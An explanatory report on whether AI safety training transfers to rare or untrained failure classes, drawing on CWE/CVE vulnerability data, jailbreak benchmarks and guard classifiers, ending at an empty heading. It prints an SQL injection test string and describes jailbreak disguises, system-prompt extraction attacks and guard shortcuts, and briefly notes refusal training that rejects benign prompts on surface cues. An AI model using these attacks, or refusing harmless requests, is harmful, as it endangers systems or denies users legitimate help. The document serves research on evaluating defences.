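# Does safety training on common failures carry over to rare and new ones? Evidence from software weaknesses, jailbreak defence and content moderation

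## Failure classes, safety training and the question of transfer

Safety training is any training meant to make an AI model avoid, refuse or detect failures, such as insecure code or help with a crime. Developers build it mostly from the failures they see most often, since those supply the most examples. Failures that are rare or absent in the training examples can also cause harm. The question of transfer is how far safety training carries over to these failures.

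Suppose a company trains a code model, a language model that writes programs, on thousands of examples of SQL injection. SQL is the usual language for giving commands to a database, and the flaw occurs when a program pastes a user's text straight into a command. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-89*, a program looks up a user's items by a name that the user types. An attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Because 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every item, including other people's. The standard repair is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, as data that the database does not execute.

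The same training set holds few or no examples of hard-coded passwords. MITRE's *CWE-798* illustrates the flaw with one line of Java that opens a database connection using the name "scott" and the password "tiger", both written in the source code. The line works, but anyone who has the program, even just the compiled file, can read the password, and the owner cannot change it without patching the program. If a customer asks the model for a small web application with a database, the model has been trained extensively to parameterise the query, but it is much less clear how it will handle the password.

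Both flaws have done damage in real products. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) record *CVE-2023-34362* describes an SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit Transfer that could let an attacker without an account into its database. Attackers exploited the flaw in May and June 2023. NVD's *CVE-2010-2772* (2010) describes a hard-coded password in Siemens industrial control software. The Stuxnet worm used this password in July 2010.

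### CWE, CVE and what counts as a class

The two kinds of number in those titles come from related catalogues. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of weakness in software and hardware. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one particular vulnerability. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a weakness is an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, while a vulnerability is a specific instance that someone can exploit in a particular product. One CWE entry can therefore correspond to many CVE records.

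A CVE number consists of the prefix, a year and a running number. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the year is that of assignment or publication, not discovery. Records usually also carry a CWE label for the type of weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the MOVEit flaw, lists its type as CWE-89. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of CVEs published in 2024 at over 40,000. So many labelled cases make software weaknesses a convenient test bed for transfer, although a few types account for most of the labels.

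A failure class is a named kind of failure, such as SQL injection, a category of harmful content, or a family of jailbreaks (prompts that people write to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse). The word "class" is used more loosely here than in the CWE, where it refers to one level of a hierarchy. MITRE's *Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends* describes four levels, from most to least abstract: pillars, classes, bases and variants. Bases are specific enough to suggest how to find and prevent the flaw, and variants typically belong to one language or technology.

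SQL injection and hard-coded credentials are both bases in the CWE. The hard-coded credentials base has two variants, the hard-coded password (CWE-259) and the hard-coded cryptographic key (CWE-321). A model trained on the base has already seen most of what its variants contain, so CWE-259 would be new to it only in a technical sense. The two bases have different parent categories in one of the CWE's views, which places SQL injection under general injection flaws and hard-coded credentials under improper authentication. The distance between two classes in the tree is only a rough guide to how different they are because, as MITRE concedes, weaknesses are hard to sort by any single characteristic.

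Common classes are the few that supply most of the training examples, and rare classes are the many that supply only a few each. Machine-learning researchers call them the head and the tail of the distribution. A new class has no examples in the safety training. The difference between rare and new classes matters because a model that gets better at a rare class may have learned from that class's few examples, which isn't possible with a new class. Researchers can create a new class, called a held-out class, by removing a class from the training data and keeping it for the test.

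Transfer is an improvement on a class of failure that the safety training did not include, caused by training on other classes. A class is "new" if it was absent from the safety training, even if the model saw it in earlier training. For example, a code model has almost certainly read about hard-coded passwords in the text and code it first learned from, and it may already avoid them. Good behaviour on a new class is therefore evidence of transfer only if the model does better than it did before the safety training.

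### How developers train for safety

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce good examples. For code, an example might be a programming task with a secure solution. For a chatbot, it might be a dangerous request with a suitable answer, sometimes with a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI makes such examples. The developers attach a written safety policy to the request and tell a model to consult it before answering. They record the reasoning and the answer, discard answers that a second model judges unsafe, and then train on the remaining examples without the policy attached, so that the trained model has to reason its way to the policy without being shown it.

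Preference learning and reinforcement learning work on answers that the model produces itself. In the former, people or other models compare two answers and training pushes the model towards the better one. In the latter, each answer earns a numerical reward. The reward that Yuan and colleagues use is a product,

r = h × s,

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. A very helpful answer that seriously breaks the policy (h = 0.9, s = 0) earns nothing, while a polite refusal that offers a safe alternative (h = 0.5, s = 1) earns 0.5. Secure coding has a similar double demand, since a program that resists attack by doing nothing is useless. The secure-and-correct rate is the share of generated programs that both work and resist the tested exploit.

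Refusal training, which can use any of these methods, has the narrower aim of teaching the model to comply with safe requests and decline unsafe ones. Yuan and colleagues object that it puts more emphasis on when to refuse than on what makes an answer unsafe, which bears directly on transfer.

A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or harmful, without changing the main model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that judges a request before the main model receives it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, compares a design with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs to designs in which one classifier reads the whole exchange. Some guards wait for the complete answer and others check each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), and many also name the category of harm.

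### The disguise and the subject

Harmful requests vary by harm category and by attack family. A harm category is the subject of the request, such as fraud or self-harm, whatever the wording. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that disguise requests in the same way, such as through role-play or by writing the request in a code. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat the two as independent dimensions. Their benchmark, for the industry consortium MLCommons, takes plain requests from eleven harm categories and rewrites them with known jailbreak methods, so that any method can be combined with any category. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, likewise classifies its cases by the unsafe outcome and by the strategy that hides the intent.

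A defence can transfer along one of these dimensions and fail along the other. Suppose developers train a model to refuse role-play requests about fraud and weapons. The model might then also refuse role-play requests about self-harm, a new category in a familiar disguise, but still answer a question about fraud written in cipher. Alternatively, it might recognise fraud in any disguise but fail to recognise requests about self-harm. A claim that a jailbreak defence "generalises" could refer to either outcome.

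### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 100 programs, 10 of which contain a flaw. It flags 8 of the flawed programs and 9 of the 90 clean ones. Recall is the share of real failures it catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 17, or 47%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.59.

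Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone must choose the score above which the detector raises a flag. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids that choice. It is the chance that a randomly picked flawed program scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. Pairing each of the 10 flawed programs with each of the 90 clean ones gives 900 pairs. If the flawed program scores higher in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

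Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 90 of these 100 programs correctly. For this reason, Google's machine-learning course advises against using accuracy for imbalanced data. Good results on common classes can likewise hide poor results on rare ones. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a detector that scores 0.9 on SQL injection and 0.1 on hard-coded passwords gets 0.5, no matter how much more common SQL injection is.

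### A general concept or surface patterns

A model may learn a general concept from its training examples, or it may learn surface patterns of each class. Thousands of cases of SQL injection could teach it that untrusted input, meaning text from outside the program, may be hostile and must not act as a command. MITRE gives programmers the same idea as a rule, "Assume all input is malicious." The model could instead learn to associate the failure with certain function names, or with a quotation mark next to a plus sign. Such a pattern is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the failure.

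Human programmers take shortcuts too. Some try to stop SQL injection by stripping out suspicious characters, and MITRE warns that such lists of forbidden inputs are full of loopholes, because an attacker can aim at a field that needs no quotation mark. The filter also mangles the surname O'Reilly, whose apostrophe is harmless. A model that had learned only the look of SQL injection should err in both directions as well, missing attacks that look different and objecting to innocent code that looks the same. The predictions come apart most clearly when the training covered SQL injection and nothing else:

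| Case absent from training | If the model learned "untrusted input is dangerous" | If it learned the look of SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| A program pastes a user's text into an operating-system command | Improvement | Some improvement, because the code looks similar |
| A program rebuilds an object from data that a user sent, which can run hidden code | Improvement | None |
| A password sits in the source code | Little or none | None |
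| A program joins fixed pieces of SQL and uses no outside text | No false alarm | False alarms |

The opening case is an awkward test because a hard-coded password involves no untrusted input. A model could fully understand the danger of untrusted input and still write "tiger" into the source, so failure on passwords does not show that it learned only patterns. Only a broader lesson, perhaps that an attacker will use whatever a program exposes, would cover both flaws. Success on operating-system commands does not show that the model learned a concept either. The second and fourth rows are more informative, because concept and appearance differ there. Training may also make the model warier of everything, which would raise both recall on a held-out class and the false positive rate.

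The same two explanations are possible for refusals. If a model has learned why helping with fraud is harmful, it should refuse fraud requests that are disguised in unfamiliar ways, and it might apply the same reasoning to a harm category held out of training. It should do neither if it has learned only which phrasings precede a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards more constructive refusals, cites the concern that safety centred on refusals often depends on such surface behaviour. Maple and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may train a system to recognise the marks of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when its content is benign. Such a system would look robust against familiar attack families even though it had learned little about harm.

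A guard classifier's training data can show where a shortcut might come from. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports how refusals were labelled in two guard training sets. One had 10,651 refusals labelled "unharmful" and none labelled "harmful"; the other had 19,636 and 114. A guard could fit nearly all of these examples by learning to label any answer containing an apology "unharmful". A guard that learned this would tend to pass harmful answers that opened with "I'm sorry", as much in the categories it had trained on as in those it had not.

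## How software weaknesses are distributed

The CWE catalogue grew out of reported cases. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces it to PLOVER, a list that sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types of flaw, or about five per type. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The catalogue has 1,477 entries in all because it also numbers the views and groupings that organise the weaknesses.

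### From pillar to variant

The CWE-1000 view is meant to include every weakness. MITRE arranges it mainly by the behaviour behind each mistake rather than by where the flaw appears in code or how someone would detect it, according to the *CWE VIEW* page for CWE-1000. The guide Risk Based Prioritization counts ten top-level categories, called pillars: improper access control, improper neutralisation (failing to make input harmless, as in SQL injection), improper control of a resource through its lifetime, improper handling of exceptional conditions, improper adherence to coding standards, improper interaction between components that each behave correctly, incorrect calculation, incorrect comparison, insufficient control flow management and protection mechanism failure.

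One branch starts at the pillar improper access control (CWE-284), the failure to keep unauthorised people from a resource. Below it is the base insufficient granularity of access control (CWE-1220), in which the product has controls, but they are too broad. In a hardware variant of that base, CWE-1222, a single lock bit protects a large region of memory addresses, including some that software needs to write to while the machine runs. The system must set the bit at start-up to protect its configuration, which blocks those writes. This branch has no class between its pillar and base, so not every branch includes every level.

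Hard-coded passwords are irregular in another way. The variant (CWE-259) sits under the hard-coded credentials base (CWE-798), which MITRE gives three parents. Two are classes, the use of weak credentials and the lack of administrator control over security, and the third is another base, the use of a fixed value where the value should change. Counting steps through the tree to measure the distance between two weaknesses may therefore give several answers.

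### Reported flaws and exploited flaws

MITRE's latest annual ranking of software weaknesses covers 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) counts 28,336 labels for the top 25 types, an average of about 1,130 each. The next 15 types received 3,199 labels, or about 210 each, according to MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights*. The records contained 571 of the 944 weaknesses in the catalogue at the time, so more than a third had no reported case that year.

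Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser, is first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL injection is second, followed by cross-site request forgery (a malicious link makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend), missing authorisation, and out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside the memory it set aside.

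The ranking follows a formula from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025):

score = Fr × Sv × 100

Fr is the number of records for a type and Sv is their average severity. MITRE rescales both to run from 0 for the lowest value in the data to 1 for the highest. A type with the highest severity but an Fr of 0.1 scores 10, less than the 50 that the most common type would score with an Sv of 0.5. The rarest type scores 0 however much damage it does. MITRE intends this because it thinks mistakes developers aren't making don't belong on the list. That is sensible for setting priorities, but a low rank isn't evidence that a flaw is mild.

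The mix of weaknesses that attackers exploit differs from the mix that is reported. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applies the same formula to the 182 records that appear both in that catalogue and in the year's data. The table compares the two rankings for eight types. The rank of hard-coded credentials comes from MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* list, which covers places 26 to 40.

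| Type | Rank among all reported flaws | Rank among exploited flaws | Exploited CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 2 | Outside the top 10 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | 3 | Outside the top 10 | 0 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 15 | 5 | 11 |
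| Missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306) | 21 | 4 | 11 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 23 | Outside the top 10 | 2 |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 35 | Outside the top 10 | 2 |

The exploited list also has gaps. Part of a request-forgery attack happens outside the victim organisation's network, so the organisation's monitoring may never detect the attack. This may partly explain the zero in the table.

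### Skew in the training sets

Vulnerability detectors learn from much smaller collections. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui et al., 2025) examines seven public datasets that pair vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. In the six with CWE labels, the 5 to 10 most common weakness types typically make up 55–80% of the samples. The most common type outnumbers the least common by 11 to 1 in DiverseVul, the most balanced dataset, and by 155 to 1 in CleanVul.

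Li and colleagues then merged the datasets and counted the samples of each weakness type on MITRE's Top 25 list at the time. Improper input validation (CWE-20) outnumbered hard-coded credentials by 166 to 1. The largest types have a little over 3,000 samples, so hard-coded credentials would have around twenty. GCVE's *Use of Hard-coded Credentials*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 2,456 vulnerabilities under that label. The database merges several sources and may count some flaws twice, but even half that number would far exceed twenty.

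Part of the 166 to 1 ratio comes from differences in how broad the labels are. "Improper input validation" could also describe many injection flaws, whereas "hard-coded credentials" is narrow.

### Why a dataset can miss a dangerous flaw

How common a weakness is in a dataset depends heavily on which projects the dataset covers. Memory errors dominate BigVul and PrimeVul, which consist of C and C++ code. Those languages let a program read or write past the end of a block of memory, which Java and Python normally prevent. Web flaws dominate CleanVul and SafeCoder, and SQL injection is prominent in CVEfixes. A flaw can be rare in one of these datasets simply because the dataset leaves out the kinds of projects where it usually occurs.

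All seven datasets also need source code from before and after the repair. According to MITRE, hard-coded credentials are often found in industrial control equipment. Its examples of the weakness include a safety system, a Wi-Fi router and an internet-connected feeder for dogs and cats. Manufacturers often keep the code for such products private, so researchers can't collect the functions they need.

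Tools also affect the counts. MITRE says that reported and exploited flaws differ partly because code scanners find some types easily. A tester who probes a product from outside will usually miss a built-in account with a hard-coded password, because nothing outside the code reveals it. Automated tools can search the code, but MITRE notes that experts disagree about how well these tools find hard-coded passwords used to check incoming logins.

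Reporting and labelling practices also affect the counts. The organisations that assign CVE numbers often choose the CWE labels, and one prolific organisation frequently attached both a specific label and its more general parent. MITRE removed the parents because they would have inflated the counts for general types. Until 2025, MITRE also folded all labels into a simplified set of 130 types. The 2024 data contained 128 types, according to MITRE's *2024 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights*, and the 2025 data contained 571, largely because MITRE stopped simplifying the labels. Improper privilege management (CWE-269) had 219 records in the 2025 data, but MITRE calculates that it would have had 633 if records labelled with its more specific children had counted towards it. The same change may partly explain why hard-coded credentials fell from 22nd place to 35th. Records labelled with the password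 variant no longer count towards that type.

Li and colleagues single out hard-coded credentials and command injection (CWE-77) as types that are infrequent in the data but can have catastrophic consequences. A hard-coded password is the same in every installation of a product, so a single leak exposes them all and a worm can spread from one to the next. Command injection lets an outsider enter text that the program runs as a command. The count for CWE-77 is low partly because command injection aimed at the operating system is counted separately as CWE-78, the most exploited type in the table. Training on CWE-78 therefore gives a model examples closely related to CWE-77, even if few samples have the CWE-77 label.

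### Wrong labels and repeated code

Li and colleagues compared the datasets' CWE labels with those in the National Vulnerability Database as of December 2024. The labels matched for 75% of PrimeVul's samples, 71% of BigVul's and 43% of DiverseVul's. They corrected 12,127 labels across all the datasets and attribute the mismatches largely to outdated or missing annotations.

The labels in the public records are also imperfect. For the 2025 ranking, MITRE flagged 9,468 records, 24% of the total, because their labels were too abstract, commonly misused or at odds with keywords in the description. The organisations that published these records confirmed or corrected 2,459 of them.

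Labelling errors do the most harm to rare types. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 samples of one type and 20 of another. If 1% of the common type's samples are mislabelled as the rare type, the rare type gains 30 wrong samples, more than its 20 correct ones, while the common type loses only 1% of its samples. Errors can also hide rare cases. If someone labels a hard-coded password "improper authentication", it will stay in the training set when a researcher removes everything labelled CWE-798 (use of hard-coded credentials).

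Datasets can also be wrong about the more basic question of whether a function is vulnerable at all. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies that found 20–71% of these labels inaccurate. A programmer who fixes a flaw may tidy up unrelated functions in the same update, and a dataset that labels every changed function as vulnerable will mislabel those.

The datasets also contain a lot of repetition. Together they had 304,726 pairs of supposedly vulnerable and repaired functions. Li and colleagues removed 22,767 repeated pairs, most of them from CVEfixes, which lost 54% of its contents. They also removed 180,241 pairs, nearly all from BigVul, whose two versions were identical and so contained no repair to learn from. Another 973 pairs contradicted each other, with the same code marked as vulnerable in one and fixed in another. That left 100,745 pairs, about a third of the original number, before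 any comparison between datasets. Some datasets also overlap heavily, with 69.8% of PrimeVul's samples appearing in DiverseVul.

Repetition can leave few distinct examples of a rare type. At CVEfixes' rate of repetition, twenty samples would contain about nine different functions. If a model were tested on those nine and had memorised one from another dataset, its recall would be up to 11 percentage points too high. The number of distinct examples could be even lower, because Li and colleagues ignored only differences in spacing when they looked for copies, so a copied function with one renamed variable would count as new.

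### The catalogue as a test case

The catalogue is especially useful for studying transfer because it is public and people outside the study defined its classes. A researcher cannot easily tailor the classes to suit a result, and anyone else can repeat the experiment with the same labels.

The hierarchy also makes it possible to test transfer over different distances. A researcher could train a model on hard-coded passwords, test it on hard-coded cryptographic keys, which share the same parent, and then test it on SQL injection. Even short distances matter in practice. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulInstruct*, cite a finding by Google's Project Zero that at least half of 18 zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed in 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists.)

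Researchers can also test decisively for many software flaws. To test a program for SQL injection, a researcher can type in `name' OR 'a'='a` and see whether other people's items come back. The researcher doesn't have to judge how harmful the result is, as they would with a chatbot's answer. Testing works less well for a password in the source code, because the program runs normally and someone has to find the password by reading or searching the code.

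Unclear boundaries between classes weaken the test. Version 5.0 of the catalogue introduced an "Overlaps" relation for entries that partly cover the same weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE-259* discusses splitting hard-coded passwords into those that a product uses to check incoming logins and those that it uses to log in elsewhere. It advises against the split, although it concedes that the two probably differ in their consequences and ease of detection. The Top 25 mixes levels of the tree, with the pillar "improper access control" in 19th place and missing authorisation, one form of it, in fourth. Risk Based Prioritization warns that two people who follow different paths down the tree may label the same flaw differently.

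These problems matter for transfer because a model may have trained on a supposedly new class under another name. CWE-1000 organises weaknesses by behaviour, not by how the code looks, so a model that relied on surface patterns might transfer well between distant entries and badly between neighbouring ones. Version 5.0 may allow a better measure of distance, since MITRE can now record which dimensions two related weaknesses differ on, such as behaviour or resource.

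Some labels also cannot be verified from the code that a detector sees. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a program that makes an encrypted connection to a server without checking that the server's certificate carries the right name. An impostor with some other valid certificate could take the server's place, but the code connects successfully and may look correct to anyone who doesn't know that the check is required. They also cite research that found that most functions in widely used benchmarks cannot be classified reliably without knowing how the rest of the program uses them. A detector may fail on such a function because it lacks this information, regardless of what it has learned about the class.

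Software weaknesses differ most from jailbreaks and harmful requests in that they are defined without reference to intent. MITRE defines a weakness as a condition in a product that could contribute to vulnerabilities. A password written into the source code is the same flaw whether the programmer was careless or planning a theft. For a chatbot, the purpose of a request can decide whether an answer is harmful, and a person who writes jailbreaks will change the wording until one works. The functions in a vulnerability dataset do not change in response to the detector, so even if training on some software weaknesses carried over very well to others, that would be weak evidence about defences against people who adapt.

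## How transfer to an untrained class is measured

To measure transfer, researchers keep a class of failure out of the safety training and test the model on that class before and after that training. They differ in what they keep out, so the same score can mean quite different things. Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed 227 studies of vulnerability detection with language models and found that studies often use their own datasets, metrics and ways of splitting the data, which makes fair comparison difficult. The table sets out six designs for measuring transfer to hard-coded passwords, roughly from the most lenient to the strictest.

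| Design | What the researcher tests on | What the training may still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random sample of all the examples | Other examples of every class, including near copies |
| Common/rare split | Common and rare classes, scored separately | A few hard-coded passwords |
| Leave one class out | All the hard-coded passwords | Hard-coded cryptographic keys and other close relatives |
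| Leave a cluster out | All the flaws that involve credentials | Unrelated flaws from the same projects |
| Leave one dataset out | Everything from one collection | Hard-coded passwords from other collections |
| Cutoff date | Flaws that developers repaired after a certain date | Older hard-coded passwords |

### What each design can show

A random split of the data into training and test sets measures how well a model handles new examples of the classes it trained on. It can't show transfer to a new class, and it may overstate performance even on familiar ones. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, criticises an earlier system that reported 94–97% accuracy in assigning vulnerability reports to CWE types, because its random split often put reports about the same product, or the same pattern of flaw, in both sets.

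Comparing results on common and rare classes can reveal uneven performance. Zhu and colleagues ranked 62 CWE types by number of samples and split the list in half. The 31 rarer types held 8.3% of the vulnerable samples. Zhu and colleagues attribute their method's better results on these types to knowledge transfer. This comparison alone can't confirm that explanation, because the types are rare rather than new.

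To measure transfer to an untrained class, a researcher can remove every example of one class from the training data, train on the rest and test on the removed class. The researcher then restores that class and repeats the procedure with the next. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this design to attacks that trick a chatbot into revealing its developer's hidden instructions. The detector trained on three attack families at a time and caught, on average, 99.98% of the attacks from the fourth, with no false alarms. However, the harmless prompts in the training and test sets came from a random split of a single pool, so a detector that had learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would have done just as well.

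Classes closely related to a held-out class leak information about it if they stay in the training data. If a researcher removes hard-coded passwords but leaves in hard-coded cryptographic keys, the model still trains on secrets written into source code. Examples of the held-out class that are mislabelled as another class also leak information. Leaving out a whole cluster of related classes prevents most of this leakage, provided the researcher can tell which classes are related. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021), on recognising human actions in video, notes that earlier work compared only the names of the classes. Its split also compares how the videos look, and removes test classes that closely resemble anything from the model's earlier training. Tests on software weaknesses also need to compare both the class names and the code, because the CWE tree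 isn't arranged by how code looks.

Removing a cluster also shrinks the training set, so the model might do worse because it had less to learn from. A sensible control is to train another copy of the model after deleting the same number of examples at random from the full set.

Leaving a dataset out of training means testing on examples that different people collected in a different way. This catches shortcuts that work only on data from one collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that a detector of malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 on familiar datasets but 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues likewise compared how vulnerability detectors did on their own dataset and on a separately built benchmark. One detector did better on the outside benchmark, so the two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as familiarity. Neither comparison necessarily involves a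 new class, because the training datasets may cover the same kinds of failure.

Testing on cases from after a cutoff date guards against memorisation. *VULPO* (2025), which describes a detector for C and C++ code, trains on the earliest 80% of its samples and tests on later ones. A second test uses vulnerabilities that developers patched after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the comparison. To make the labels reliable, it includes only patches that changed a single function, which leaves 31 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. This design comes closest to real use, where a model has to handle new cases as they appear. But a new flaw can still belong to a class the model was trained on, such as SQL injection, so testing transfer would also require holding out a class, which would shrink the test set further.

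### Held out of what?

Researchers in image recognition found in 2017 that their models had already been trained on many of the classes they treated as "unseen". *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) reviews methods for recognising a class from a description, without any training images of it. One standard benchmark had 50 kinds of animal and held out ten. But the methods relied on a network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, which included six of the ten held-out animals, among them the giant panda and the leopard.

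The researchers then chose new test animals that the network had never been trained on. The best method's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.0%, and it dropped from first place to ninth of 13. On a set of bird photographs, where the network had already been trained on only one of the 50 held-out species, changing the test classes made almost no difference to the same method (33.4% against 33.3%). This suggests that earlier training on test animals had inflated the original animal scores, and that the scores fell more because this advantage was removed than because the test classes changed.

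Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses enormous amounts of public text and code. Suppose that training on SQL injection alone makes a code model stop writing passwords into source code. That training may have taught the model something about security that covers both flaws, or it may only have made the model apply what it had already learned in pretraining about keeping passwords out of code.

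Both outcomes count as transfer, and a company worried about hard-coded passwords has little reason to care which occurred. The difference matters for a weakness that nobody had described when the model was pretrained, because the model would have no existing knowledge of it to draw on. A result for hard-coded passwords would then be a poor guide to whether training transfers to the new weakness.

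Two tests can help distinguish new learning from knowledge the model already had. The first is to ask the original model, before any safety training, to write secure code and keep secrets out of it. If the instruction alone produces most of the improvement, the model already had the knowledge. The second is to invent a programming library with its own security rule, which no pretraining text could have mentioned, and check whether training on ordinary weaknesses makes the model more likely to follow the rule when it is given the library's manual. This would only partly isolate new learning, because the model has already learned how manuals and security rules work.

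A held-out class is not necessarily rare. Researchers tend to need plenty of test cases, so they have a reason to hold out a class such as SQL injection, which textbooks and websites explain at length. *Zero-Shot Learning* gives some idea of how much rarity could matter. The best method was right for 15.8% of images from the 500 most populated untrained classes, but only 5.8% from the 500 least populated. The least populated classes were also narrower categories, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a model that succeeds on a well-documented held-out class is likely to do worse on an obscure one.

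### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio compares the improvement on held-out classes with the improvement on trained ones:

transfer ratio = gain on held-out classes / gain on trained classes

The gain is the fall in the failure rate, in percentage points. If training cuts failures from 40% to 10% on trained classes and from 40% to 25% on held-out ones, the gains are 30 and 15 points, and the ratio of the held-out gain to the trained gain is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the held-out classes improved as much as the trained ones, and a negative ratio means training made the held-out classes worse.

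The ratio of the held-out class's improvement to the trained classes' improvement can mislead. A held-out class that started with a failure rate of 5% can't improve by 30 points, however well the training carries over. If the trained classes barely improved, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. A better comparison measures the same class after training that excludes it and after training that includes it. Suppose failures on hard-coded passwords fall from 40% to 30% when the training leaves them out, and from 40% to 12% when it includes them. The gains are 10 and 28 points, so training on other classes achieved about 36% of the improvement from direct training. Both gains concern the same flaw, so its difficulty no longer distorts the comparison, but this method requires an extra training run.

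Measuring how much a detector gained from training requires a score from before the training. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), on a vulnerability detector that reasons before it answers, reports an F1 of 0.719 on Python weaknesses of types left out of training, against 0.723 on the full dataset. For C, the detector scored higher on the left-out types, with 0.776 against 0.737. It is unlikely to have learned more about types it never trained on, so the left-out C weaknesses were probably easier. Scores like these show how well a detector handles the left-out types, but not how much of that ability came from the training.

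Differences between tests can also be mistaken for differences in transfer. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, the best method's accuracy fell from 9.3% on classes two steps away from the training classes in a hierarchy to 2.3% on classes up to three steps away. But the method had to choose among 7,678 classes in the second test, about five times the 1,509 in the first. Accuracy fell only by a factor of four, so the larger number of options might explain the whole drop, without any effect of distance on transfer.

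When a model has to name the type of failure, its score depends on which answers it can choose from. The method that scored 53.0% on new animals was choosing among the new animals only. When the animals from its training were also possible answers, it mistook most new animals for familiar ones. It identified 1.8% of the new animals correctly, against 77.1% of the familiar ones. *Zero-Shot Learning* combines the two accuracies with a harmonic mean, here 3.5%, so that a method can't make up for failing on new classes by doing well on old ones.

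### Hits for the wrong reason

A detector can appear to transfer to an untrained class when it has only become more likely to flag any function, vulnerable or safe. Li and colleagues point out that on a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. That F1 looks respectable beside many real results, even though the detector can't distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones.

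The main measure in *VULPO* is a paired test. The model receives the vulnerable and repaired versions of some code, and succeeds only if it finds the flaw in the first and recognises that the second doesn't have it. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The same approach would work for refusals, by pairing a harmful request with a harmless one in similar words.

A correct verdict may be based on a mistake. *VULPO* checked the explanations that the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave for 5,527 correct verdicts of "vulnerable". In 65.5% of them, the model named the wrong CWE type. Although 7.5% of those answers still identified the real cause, most of the apparent detections were of some other flaw, real or imagined. In a test on a held-out class, the other flaw might well belong to a class the model had trained on, and the researcher would record transfer that had not occurred.

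### Averages and rare classes

Mosievskiy trained a small language model to read the description in a CVE record and choose one of 205 CWE types. It chose correctly for 87.4% of 27,780 test descriptions, but its macro-F1, which gives every type the same weight, was only 0.607. The 64 types with an F1 of at least 0.8 accounted for about 22,000 of the descriptions. The 32 types with an F1 below 0.3 accounted for about 278, or 1%, so misclassifying all of those descriptions would have lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

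A simpler program that mostly looked for telling words had an accuracy of 84.9%, within 2.5 percentage points of the language-model classifier, but its macro-F1 was far lower, at 0.452. It could do well on accuracy because words such as "SQL injection" in a description identify the most common types. A developer who compared the two programs on accuracy alone would see little reason to prefer the language model and would miss most of its advantage on rare types.

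These classes were rare, but they had at least some training examples. The classifier could not correctly label an example of a new class, because it can only output one of its 205 types. Mosievskiy notes that it will assign anything else to the closest of those types.

Scores for individual classes also depend on how strictly the test treats near misses. On an outside benchmark, the classifier matched the official label for 75.6% of 1,000 records, or 86.5% when Mosievskiy also accepted a parent or child of the official type. For out-of-bounds write, it matched only 24.2% of labels, largely because it had named a more specific form of the same flaw. A study that held out a narrow type and required an exact match could therefore record a failure of transfer even though the model had identified the flaw correctly.

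### How little a small test can rule out

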